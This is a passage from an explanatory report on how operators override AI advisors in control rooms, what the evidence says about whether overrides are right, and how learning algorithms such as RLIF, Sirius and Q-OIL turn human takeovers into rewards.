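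Operators may also receive more proposals than clinicians receive reminders. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year, while an advisor that makes a proposal every five minutes, day and night, makes more than 100,000 a year, although several crews share them. The clinical data cannot establish how often operators would accept proposals at that rate.

Poor timing is a more plausible parallel between hospitals and control rooms. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. An operator starting a pump may, for the same reason, dismiss a proposal about the column that they might have accepted ten minutes later.

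### Time of day, length of shift and differences between crews

None of these studies links tiredness to overrides in industrial control. The sessions at the simulated formaldehyde plant lasted two hours, half of which was training. The researchers recorded heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, but they did not report how sleepy anyone was or compare different times of day. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give decision fatigue as one reason for building their advisor but did not measure it. Ancker and colleagues counted visits and patients, which do not show how tired a clinician was.

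This evidence therefore does not show whether operators refuse more or less often at the end of a twelve-hour shift. A plant could sort its refusals by hour, but any pattern would be hard to attribute to tiredness. At night there are usually fewer engineers on site to explain an odd proposal, less maintenance is under way, and cooler air changes how the equipment performs. Any of these could change the number of refusals even if every operator were well rested.

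Differences between crews are just as hard to predict. In the clinics, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, though both groups accepted fewer than 1 percent of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on them because they have less pharmacology training. A crew of newcomers might accept more advice for a similar reason, but NESO found only a weak relationship between its engineers' total experience and their skips.

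The formaldehyde experiment gives conflicting hints about how familiarity affects operators' use of AI suggestions. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six members of the AI group and found that those more familiar with industry tended to favour the written procedures. Across all participants, however, those more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more. One of the six followed the procedures and handled the fault badly, but still rated their trust in the AI higher than the participant the researchers compared them with.

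## How often do overrides turn out to be right, and does acceptance mean approval?

An operator refuses to cut the steam to a distillation column, keeping the bottom temperature at 355 kelvin instead of the proposed 353, and the rest of the shift passes without incident. The refusal may have prevented a plant stop, or it may have wasted steam. The uneventful shift doesn't show which, because nobody ran the column at 353 kelvin.

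Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that the data include outcomes only for the options people chose. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan.

### Why a longer log does not help

Suppose a plant logs 1,000 recommendations. Operators accept 900, of which 9 lead to trouble, and refuse the other 100. The log doesn't show how many of the refused recommendations would have caused trouble, so anywhere from none to all of the refusals could have been right. Ten times as much data would give a more precise rate of trouble for the accepted recommendations but leave the refused ones as uncertain as before.

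A designer can't assume that refused and accepted recommendations were about equally risky under similar readings when the operator knew something the log left out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this problem for decision makers such as judges. For example, if an operator refused a steam cut because of a leaking pump that no instrument recorded, the cut would look as safe as one accepted under normal conditions.

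Complete records may not solve the problem either. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything the experts knew. For example, if every operator refuses steam cuts while a condenser is out for cleaning, the log has no accepted cut to compare with the refused ones. They propose using the experts' decision in place of the missing outcome in cases where experts consistently agree. In a plant, this would work if the operators agreed because they all recognised a danger, but if they agreed out of habit, the habit would be recorded as a fact about the process.

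*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that disagreement between experts can also be informative. For example, two crews might each receive 1,000 similar recommendations. The cautious crew accepts 800, of which 4 lead to trouble, and the relaxed crew accepts 950, of which 10 do. If the relaxed crew accepts everything the cautious crew would, its 150 extra acceptances account for the 6 extra cases of trouble, so the cautious crew would be right to reject about 4 percent of those 150.

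This calculation provides no information about the 50 recommendations that both crews would refuse, which are probably the most dangerous. It also requires that recommendations be assigned to crews at random, whereas real crews may differ in their shifts, equipment and workload. The paper calls the assumptions needed for a full answer overly strong.

To judge whether an override was right, researchers have to find out what would have happened under the rejected option. They can set tasks with known answers, randomly choose which overrides take effect, ask experts to review old cases, or run the rejected option in a simulator. Published results of this kind for process plant operators are hard to find, so most of the evidence below comes from factories, shops, public services and clinics.

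### Inspectors who overrule a correct prediction

The nearest industrial evidence comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where workers check circuit boards for missing or faulty components. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave 48 experienced employees the same 200 photographs, 28 of which showed defective boards. An AI system scored each board from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had detected a possible fault.

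The researchers knew which boards were defective, so they could mark every override as right or wrong. They ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Correct AI predictions overruled | Wrong AI predictions overruled | Share of overrides that were right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, score only | 6.5% | 86.4% | 25% |
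| Inspectors, score and heatmap | 1.4% | 96.9% | 64% |
| Radiologists, score only | 27.6% | 57.7% | 19% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 17.9% | 50.8% | 24% |

The last column follows from the published averages, which imply that the AI was wrong about 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. An inspector without heatmaps overruled about 4 wrong predictions and 13 correct ones. These inspectors caught most of the AI's mistakes, but about three-quarters of their overrides were wrong.

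Inspectors without heatmaps found 82 percent of the defective boards, while the AI alone would have found 93 percent. Some of their overrides must therefore have passed defective boards that the AI had flagged, so caution alone doesn't explain the overrides.

The share of overrides that are right also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it had been wrong about only 2 of the 200 boards, and the inspectors had overruled correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, the share would have fallen from 25 to 12 percent. Improving the AI can therefore lower this share even if the operators' judgment is just as good.

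The heatmaps helped the inspectors distinguish good predictions from bad ones. The radiologists who saw them overruled fewer correct predictions but also fewer wrong ones, so part of the effect may have been that they accepted more predictions overall. A missing component is easy to confirm once someone points to the spot, but a faint shadow on a lung may stay ambiguous.

The experiment measures how well people recognise errors, which is only part of what a plant operator has to do. The correct answer for a photograph of a circuit board doesn't depend on what the inspector does next, whereas a steam cut changes the process, and its result may depend on what the operator does over the following hour.

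### Letting chance decide which overrides take effect

A company can learn what would have happened without an override by blocking some overrides at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car parts retailer. Software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each product in the test, the retailer followed the software in about 15 percent of the stores and the merchant in the rest.

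The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The losses came from mature and declining products, while overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets discounts there, and managers who specialise in one part of the range can override it with a lower price. The first experiment covered only overrides that the company's software ranked in the bottom half by expected profit margin. Blocking them for 15 days raised profit on the affected products by 237 percent, though those products were presumably making little profit to begin with.

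The second experiment covered around five million combinations of product and country and blocked every override in the treatment group. Where managers had proposed a discount, blocking it raised prices by about 14 percent and cut revenue by 38 percent, with no clear effect on profit. Profit fell when Huelden and colleagues blocked overrides whose predicted quality the software rated above the median. Blocking the lower-rated ones appeared to raise profit, but the result was not statistically significant.

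The second experiment suggests that the company would do better to block some overrides and keep others, whereas the first alone might have led it to conclude that managers should never override the algorithm. Some overrides do harm partly because managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate price for each.

Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. A manager who marks down winter coats to empty a warehouse may lose money this week but save more at the end of the season. A short evaluation can likewise misjudge plant operators who accept a small loss now to prevent a pump from failing next month.

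Randomly blocking overrides is harder to justify in a plant, because it would mean carrying out actions that an operator considers dangerous. It could be acceptable where the worst result is some wasted steam or off-specification product. Evidence from such cases would show whether operators are right about financial losses, but would reveal little about how well they judge danger.

### Forecasts and the size of an override

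Sales forecasting largely avoids the problem of selective labels. Whether a planner accepts the computer's forecast of 600 units or raises it to 650, the company can compare actual sales with both numbers.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

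Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that planners at the companies changed 75 percent of the forecasts on average. In the three companies where this helped, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes at those three companies went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism.

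They think large changes do better because planners tend to make them only when they have reliable information, such as news of a coming promotion. A planner whose large change goes wrong may have to explain it to senior managers. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing something.

This explanation may not carry over to a control room. Boder observed at refineries that operators with one problem tend to switch off the whole controller instead of the part that causes it. The largest possible override can be the easiest to make, because a small correction to one limit takes more thought. A designer who gave large overrides more weight would then be favoring what is convenient for operators.

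The fourth company, a retailer, shows how easily a researcher can judge overrides by the wrong aim. Its planners' upward changes raised the average forecast error from 32 to 65 percent. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and had never made this clear. A forecast well above likely sales could be sensible for that purpose, although the retailer had not checked whether its planners were choosing the right amount.

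More recent evidence is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little.

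### Call workers and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to see whether people override a tool more often when it is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they need a supervisor's approval to reject an investigation in the highest-risk cases. For some time, faulty database queries fed the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores they saw were wrong.

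De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool's scores should have been. Workers declined to investigate 34 percent of all the cases the tool marked as requiring investigation, and 43 percent of those it marked by mistake.

The difference was larger where the tool had underestimated the risk. Of the cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15 percent of the rest.

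De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute part of this to information the workers had beyond the score. The workers heard the call itself and could look up the family's records, where the correct data were still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers who start later would do as well. The same question may arise some years later at a plant that trains new operators alongside an advisory system.

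The study also has a problem with selective labels. For most of the analysis, "right" means agreement with the corrected score, which is itself a prediction. Social workers' visits provide a better test, but only for families the county investigated. Nobody knows how many of the cases that workers turned away should have led to a visit.

### Expert review and simulation

In medicine, researchers often ask clinicians to review old overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions at primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011 the software issued 24,849 warnings, and prescribers accepted 40 percent of them. The researchers randomly chose eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides, or 68 percent, appropriate.

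That share is high, but it covers only the prescribers who overrode warnings most often. Those with lower override rates may have chosen more carefully, or they may have accepted more warnings without checking, so the figure doesn't apply to overrides in general. Some of the remaining 158 overrides put patients at greater risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Reviewers have time and specialist knowledge that the original decision maker may have lacked, but they depend on the written record. If a doctor overrode a warning because the patient had taken both drugs for years without harm, but didn't record that reason, a reviewer may judge a sound decision to be careless.

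A simulator can run both the recommendation and the operator's choice from the same starting point, as Rosenthal's safety gate does with proposals for a simulated column. In principle, this gives the missing outcome for every refusal without harming anyone. But a simulator that doesn't include the leaking pump will make the steam cut look safe and the operator look wrong. Both methods are therefore most likely to misjudge overrides based on information only the operator had, and these may well be the most valuable overrides.

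### Private information and unfamiliar situations

People seem to help most when they have relevant information that the software lacks. The call workers could hear the caller, and the planners who made large changes often knew about a coming event. But people may not use extra information well, as the weak evidence from the 147,000 forecasts suggests. An operator who knows that a pump is noisy, for example, may overestimate how much the noise matters.

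New situations can favour people for a similar reason. Kesavan and Kushwaha's merchants did better than the software on growing products and worse on mature and declining ones. An algorithm that learns from past sales has much less data on a new product than on an old one. In a plant, the equivalent of a new product could be a different feedstock or the first week after a major repair. The controller has the advantage during steady running.

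In a new situation, a person has an advantage over the automation only if their understanding still holds. In an emergency, that understanding may fail at the same time as the automation. Accidents at nuclear power stations include cases where operators' understanding held and cases where it failed.

### Three Mile Island and Forsmark

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it was shut. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered emergency pumps that forced more water into the reactor.

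The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. They had been trained to avoid filling the tank completely, so within a few minutes they stopped one emergency pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other. The reactor core overheated, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have remained fairly insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

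Overriding a safety system's automatic action was more serious than refusing an advisor's proposal. But like people who make good overrides, the operators were trained, acted deliberately, and were trying to protect the plant. If the control system had required a reason, they could honestly have entered "safety".

The commission also examined an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, where a relief valve also stuck open in September 1977 and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too soon. That reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and suffered no damage. Judged by their results, the Davis-Besse decision would seem acceptable and the later one disastrous. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome doesn't show that a decision was good, because the outcome also depends on events the decision maker can't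 control.

The automation did too little at Sweden's Forsmark plant on 25 July 2006, when a short circuit outside the plant disturbed the electrical systems of its first reactor and the reactor shut down. Two of the four backup supplies meant to provide uninterrupted power failed, and two of the plant's four internal safety networks lost power. According to an event report in the Laka Foundation's archive, many control room readings also disappeared, which made it hard for staff to supervise the plant.

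The operators restored power manually after about 22 minutes. Accounts differ on what they did. According to World Nuclear News' *Forsmark investigation*, they started two emergency diesel generators that had failed to start automatically. Nuclear Engineering International reports that all four generators started but two networks stayed without power until someone switched them manually. The incident released no radioactive substances, according to *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a report by the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, the regulator at the time.

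World Nuclear News reports, however, that the regulator criticised the plant's management for then waiting until the next day to order a cold shutdown, a state in which the reactor is cool and depressurised. One incident can include both a quick action by an operator and a slow one by a manager, so a single verdict on "the human response" would hide the difference.

A count of overrides would include the harmful intervention at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back something the automation was doing. It would omit the helpful one at Forsmark, where operators supplied a missing action rather than refusing one. A designer who learned only from overrides would therefore have no record of the helpful intervention.

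At Three Mile Island, a misleading light supported the operators' false picture of the plant, whereas at Forsmark readings were missing. Operators can at least notice a blank display and allow for it. The regulator required Forsmark to secure its control-room displays against a loss of electricity before restarting, according to a message published by the power exchange Nord Pool (2006).

### Accepting advice without checking it

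Operators let most recommendations through, but their acceptance may not mean approval. Research on automation bias shows that people tend to accept a system's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice despite other information that contradicts it.

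An operator makes an omission error by overlooking a flooding column because the advisor has proposed nothing, and a commission error by accepting a steam cut after hearing that the bottom pump is leaking. The log would contain no override in either case. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

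In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check suggestions they believe come from an AI. They asked 2,784 people online to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

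People caught some types of error far more often than others. They rejected 82 percent of figures with a digit wrong or a similar slip, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31 percent when seeing the mistake required understanding the reporting rules. In one table the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent of people accepted it.

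People accepted errors when they couldn't recognise them, and also rejected a correct answer that they didn't understand. If plant operators behave similarly, they will notice when an advisor proposes 35 kelvin instead of 355, but may miss a plausible temperature meant for a different feedstock.

Sceptics of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, so doubting them was usually right. With an advisor that is wrong once in a hundred times, the same scepticism would produce mostly mistaken refusals, so this result doesn't mean that a plant should recruit sceptics.

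### Approved, unnoticed or not worth the effort

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a rejection required. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. A designer who compared acceptance rates would have wrongly concluded that one group received better suggestions, when the suggestions were equally good in both.

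Acceptance is similarly hard to interpret at the county's hotline. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have classed as highest-risk. Afterward, they investigated 71 percent of such cases. The score may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to avoid asking a supervisor for permission to disagree.

Operators may also accept a recommendation only temporarily. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of medication alerts, found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. An operator could likewise approve a new setpoint to clear a message from the screen, then restore the old value ten minutes later. Unless someone links the two entries, the log will show an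 acceptance followed by a seemingly unrelated manual change.

Other recommendations pass because people have stopped paying attention. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecasting meetings change more of the early forecasts and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, several participants at first didn't notice that a suggestion had appeared. When a recommendation takes effect unless someone stops it, failing to notice it looks the same as approving it.

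An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An advisor running in closed loop makes 1,000 recommendations, and the operators read 400 of them. They approve of 360 and disapprove of 40, but they stop only 20 of those 40 because the other 20 would do too little harm to justify writing an explanation.

| What happened | Number | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Read and approved | 360 | Not overridden |
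| Read, disliked and allowed to run | 20 | Not overridden |
| Never read | 600 | Not overridden |
| Read and stopped | 20 | Overridden |

Operators let 98 percent of the logged recommendations stand, although they approved of only 36 percent. If the plant then lets the vendor close another control loop because operators rarely object, the operators will have even more recommendations to watch and may read a smaller share of them.

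## How do learning algorithms turn overrides into a reward?

Most methods for learning from overrides come from robotics, where researchers call it an intervention when a person watching a robot temporarily takes over the controls. Some methods treat an intervention as a sign that the robot just did something wrong, some treat it as a demonstration of what to do instead, and some also treat the absence of an intervention as approval. Each interpretation depends on assumptions about when people intervene and how well they control the robot when they do.

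### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of the process, s, and takes an action, a. For a distillation column, the state might be the current temperatures, pressures and flows, and the action a new temperature setpoint. The program's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action the program receives a reward, r, and the goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

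Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, by a factor γ (slightly below 1) for each step of delay. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the program can expect from that action onwards:

Q(s, a) = r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The program starts without knowing these values, so it keeps an estimate, called a critic, and corrects it with experience.

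The formula passes rewards backwards in time. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action earns −1, with no rewards after it. The action before it then has a value of −0.9, and the one before that −0.81. A program can therefore learn to avoid an action that is harmless in itself but leads to trouble a few steps later.

### A penalty for each takeover

If a designer already has a reward for the task, the simplest method is to subtract something from it whenever a person takes over. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, use

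new reward = r + p, if a person has just taken over
new reward = r, otherwise

where p is a negative number. Their simulated cars had to turn left across traffic that would not give way, or keep their place in a motorway jam. Completing the task earned 10 points and a collision cost 10. A takeover also cost 10, so training treated a nervous supervisor's grab for the wheel as seriously as a crash.

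The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover, since the person is in control from then on. The program stores the penalty with the person's first action, so it lowers the estimated value of the car's earlier mistake only when the algorithm passes value estimates back to earlier steps.

Wu and colleagues assume that people step in only when the car is behaving badly. They offer a proof that the penalty then leaves the best policy unchanged. It relies on an earlier result about extra rewards of the form

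γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a fixed score for each state. Such rewards cancel out over time, because whatever the program pays on entering a bad state it gets back on leaving. The proof requires a supervisor who always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable and never changes their mind about which states those are. Wu and colleagues concede that this is hard to maintain in practice, because a person's mental and physical condition varies and different people judge differently.

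The proof also appears to have a gap. The formula includes an offsetting reward when the car leaves an unacceptable state, but the algorithm never gives one. The penalty could therefore change which policy is best even if the supervisor is perfectly consistent.

The method is designed for corrections that are useful but uneven in quality. The program copies them, practising most often on those its critic rates well above the program's own choice. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing a third of the corrections with random actions, which barely changed how far the trained cars drove. But they didn't alter the timing of the takeovers, which came from a software model of a person. The test shows some tolerance of bad corrections but doesn't establish what happens when the penalties are misplaced.

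### The takeover as the only reward

When a designer has no task reward, takeovers can serve as the only reward signal. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, so training searches for the policy that people interrupt least.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake late. A car penalized for the intervention can learn to keep its distance, because the penalty also counts against the earlier decisions that brought it too close. The method can therefore work even if the person's corrections are poor, as long as they intervene at the right moments.

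Luo and colleagues tested this mostly with simulated experts. Each expert has its own way of acting and a separate value function, Q_ref, which stands for its judgement. The chance of a takeover is

β, if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ
1 − β, otherwise.

When β is 0.95, the expert intervenes 95 percent of the time if the robot's action is worse than the expert's own by more than δ, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Treating judgement and skill separately makes it possible to model people who can see that a robot is doing badly but couldn't do the job themselves.

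Under this model, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(G_ref, G_exp) + δ·ε/(1 − γ).

Here G_ref is the shortfall of the policy behind the expert's judgement, G_exp is the shortfall of the expert's own actions, and ε reflects how often the learned policy departs from them. For a method that copies corrections, the first term is G_exp alone. If an expert's judgement is 5 points short of perfect and their own control is 40 points short, switching from copying corrections to using overrides as a reward reduces the first term from 40 to 5.

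The results for a simulated two-legged walker show how much depends on timing. Scores are relative to a reference expert at 100.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on judgement | RLIF, random takeovers | Copying, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |

RLIF trained a good walker even from a very poor expert when the takeovers were well timed. When they were random, it did about as well as copying the expert, perhaps because it had little else to learn from. But the random results varied widely between runs, and the pattern didn't hold in every task. A one-legged hopper scored 104 after random takeovers by an expert that scored about 40. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the takeovers were well judged.

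Luo and colleagues also had a real person supervise a robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. Human timing was evidently good enough for a short task in which a miss is easy to see.

### Learning from the absence of a takeover

RLIF gives a reward of 0 to every step except those just before a takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, infer more from the uninterrupted steps. They assume that an expert lets the robot act within a region of "good enough" behaviour, even when the expert would have acted differently, and that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves that region and steers it back.

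The program learns a score for each action. The score is again written Q, but here a high number is bad, and it doesn't add up future rewards. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions the expert let pass;
- Q(s, a) > B for actions shortly before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the expert's own action a and any alternative a′.

Training penalizes the program for breaking a condition, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose the threshold B is 0, the program scores a cut in steam at −0.4, and the operator then takes over. The penalty is 0.4, and it disappears once training raises the score to 0. After that, nothing pushes the score higher.

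The threshold gives the program no reason to prefer an excellent action to a barely tolerable one if nobody stopped either. The method is therefore better suited to learning what is acceptable than what is best. It also needs little expert input. Spencer and colleagues report that a car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

In a control room, however, the first condition would treat every recommendation that the operators never read as acceptable. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from both the presence and the absence of interventions, but it explicitly models how interventions come about. Such a model could in principle include the chance that nobody was looking, though someone would first have to measure how often that happens.

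### Copying the correction

A designer can also skip the reward and train the program to imitate people. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this, called Sirius, which sorts each recorded step into one of four groups: demonstrations given before the robot started work, the robot's ordinary actions, human interventions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention.

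Each group then gets a weight,

w = (share of training the designer wants) / (share of the recorded data),

and the program learns to make the recorded actions more probable in proportion to their weights. Liu and colleagues want interventions to make up half of the training. If they are only a tenth of the data, each one counts five times. Demonstrations keep their original share. The 15 actions before an intervention get a weight of zero, because the person takes about two seconds to react and the robot may already have been going wrong during that time.

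Sirius therefore assumes that people intervene when the robot is failing or about to fail, and that their corrections are worth copying. Its forerunner, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), assumed slightly different timing, with people taking over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck (a hard part of the task) and handing back control once it is through. Under that assumption, an intervention indicates difficulty, which may be unrelated to danger.

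On real robots that inserted gears and packed coffee pods, Sirius had a success rate 27 percent higher than earlier methods. Only one person supervised each task, so the results don't show whether the same weights would suit a more cautious or slower supervisor.

Liu and colleagues also tried turning the same records into rewards, giving 1 for completing the task, 0.25 for an intervention step, −0.25 for a step shortly before one, and 0 for the rest. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm using these rewards did worse than weighted copying. One likely reason is that the supervisor always rescued the robot, so the records contained no failures from which to learn the consequences of bad actions. Plant logs will have a similar gap wherever operators and interlocks prevent failures.

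### Inferring a reward from people's choices

The methods described so far fix in advance the value of an override, or how much to copy it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off as choices that reveal what a person values. The program then looks for a reward that would make those choices likely.

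People make mistakes, so researchers commonly assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always:

P(option i) = exp(c·R_i) / Σ exp(c·R_j)

where R_i is the reward of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and c measures how consistent the person is. At c = 0 they choose at random, and as c grows they almost always choose the best option.

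Suppose an operator refuses a cut in steam in 90 percent of similar cases. With only two options, accept and refuse, the formula gives

c·(R_refuse − R_accept) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

If c is 1, refusing is worth 2.2 more than accepting, and if c is 0.5, it is worth 4.4 more. The refusals alone can't show whether an operator is consistent with a mild preference or erratic with a strong one. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) address a related problem by estimating a person's expertise and aims together, though from demonstrations rather than overrides.

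This approach tolerates poor corrections, but it assumes that every moment without an override is a decision to accept. The designer therefore has to know which options the operator was considering. For example, an operator who can only switch off the whole controller cannot express a preference between 353 and 355 kelvin.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) assumes much less about the person. A correction only has to be better than what it replaced, so someone who could never show the robot the best movement can still teach it. Almost anyone would seem to meet this assumption.

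### What people did when they supervised a robot

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked several of these assumptions against human behaviour. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, around 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and value function to judge the robot's and participants' actions.

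RLIF's simulated experts intervene when a single action is bad. The participants didn't behave that way. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good in the states where people intervened as in those where they didn't. Recent progress distinguished the two better. The researchers measured it as

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}),

the change in the value of the robot's situation over the last k steps. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall. In the fitted model, k is 9 and the threshold is slightly below zero, so the model responds to lost ground more than to a pause.

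The model is still a weak predictor. On held-out test data, it flagged 61 percent of the steps at which people intervened, but people intervened at only 17.5 percent of the steps it flagged. A model based on single bad actions did worse, at 45 and 11 percent, and random guessing scored about 8 percent on both. The instructions may also have contributed to the result, because participants were told to intervene when the robot was unsuccessful or making insufficient progress.

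The study measured progress towards finishing a task in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, so it can't show how people respond to danger. It does show that people intervene when a robot is merely making no progress. An operator might likewise take over from an advisor whose steam cuts have achieved nothing for half an hour, and a penalty for takeovers would then discourage harmless cuts.

The corrections were also worse than methods that copy them assume. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps needed to finish the task after each action by the number needed after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations, where 1 is ideal. Measured from start to finish, 83 percent of interventions made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 percent left the task further from completion than when they began.

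Even the weaker assumption about corrections often failed. The person's action was better than the robot's only 52 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the participant. This is not a direct test of the 2016 work, which compares whole movements rather than single actions. But a learning system that treated each corrective action as an improvement would have been wrong at least 30 percent of the time.

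These figures may underrate the participants. They often used a different strategy from the robot's final one, such as grasping an object from the other side, and both succeeded in about 70 to 80 percent of attempts. A value function learned mainly from one strategy may underrate another that works just as well. Participants also steered the arm with a special mouse while watching two camera views, which is harder than typing a setpoint. Plant operators may carry out their corrections more accurately, but that wouldn't make their choice of corrections any better.

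### Penalising the cause or rewarding the rescue

Based on this evidence, Teegavarapu and colleagues built Q-OIL, which gives a bonus to the actions a person takes during a takeover, whereas RLIF penalises the robot's action before it. They reason that even clumsy corrections lead the robot towards situations worth exploring. The table compares how the methods treat the same takeover.

| Method | Robot's last actions before the takeover | Person's actions | Separate task reward needed? |
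|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Lose value indirectly | First one carries the penalty; program copies them all | Yes |
| RLIF | Final one gets −1 | Get 0 | No |
| Spencer and colleagues | Must score as bad | Must score better than alternatives | No |
| Sirius | Left out of training | Copied with extra weight | No |
| Q-OIL | Get no bonus | Get a bonus; program also copies them lightly | Yes |

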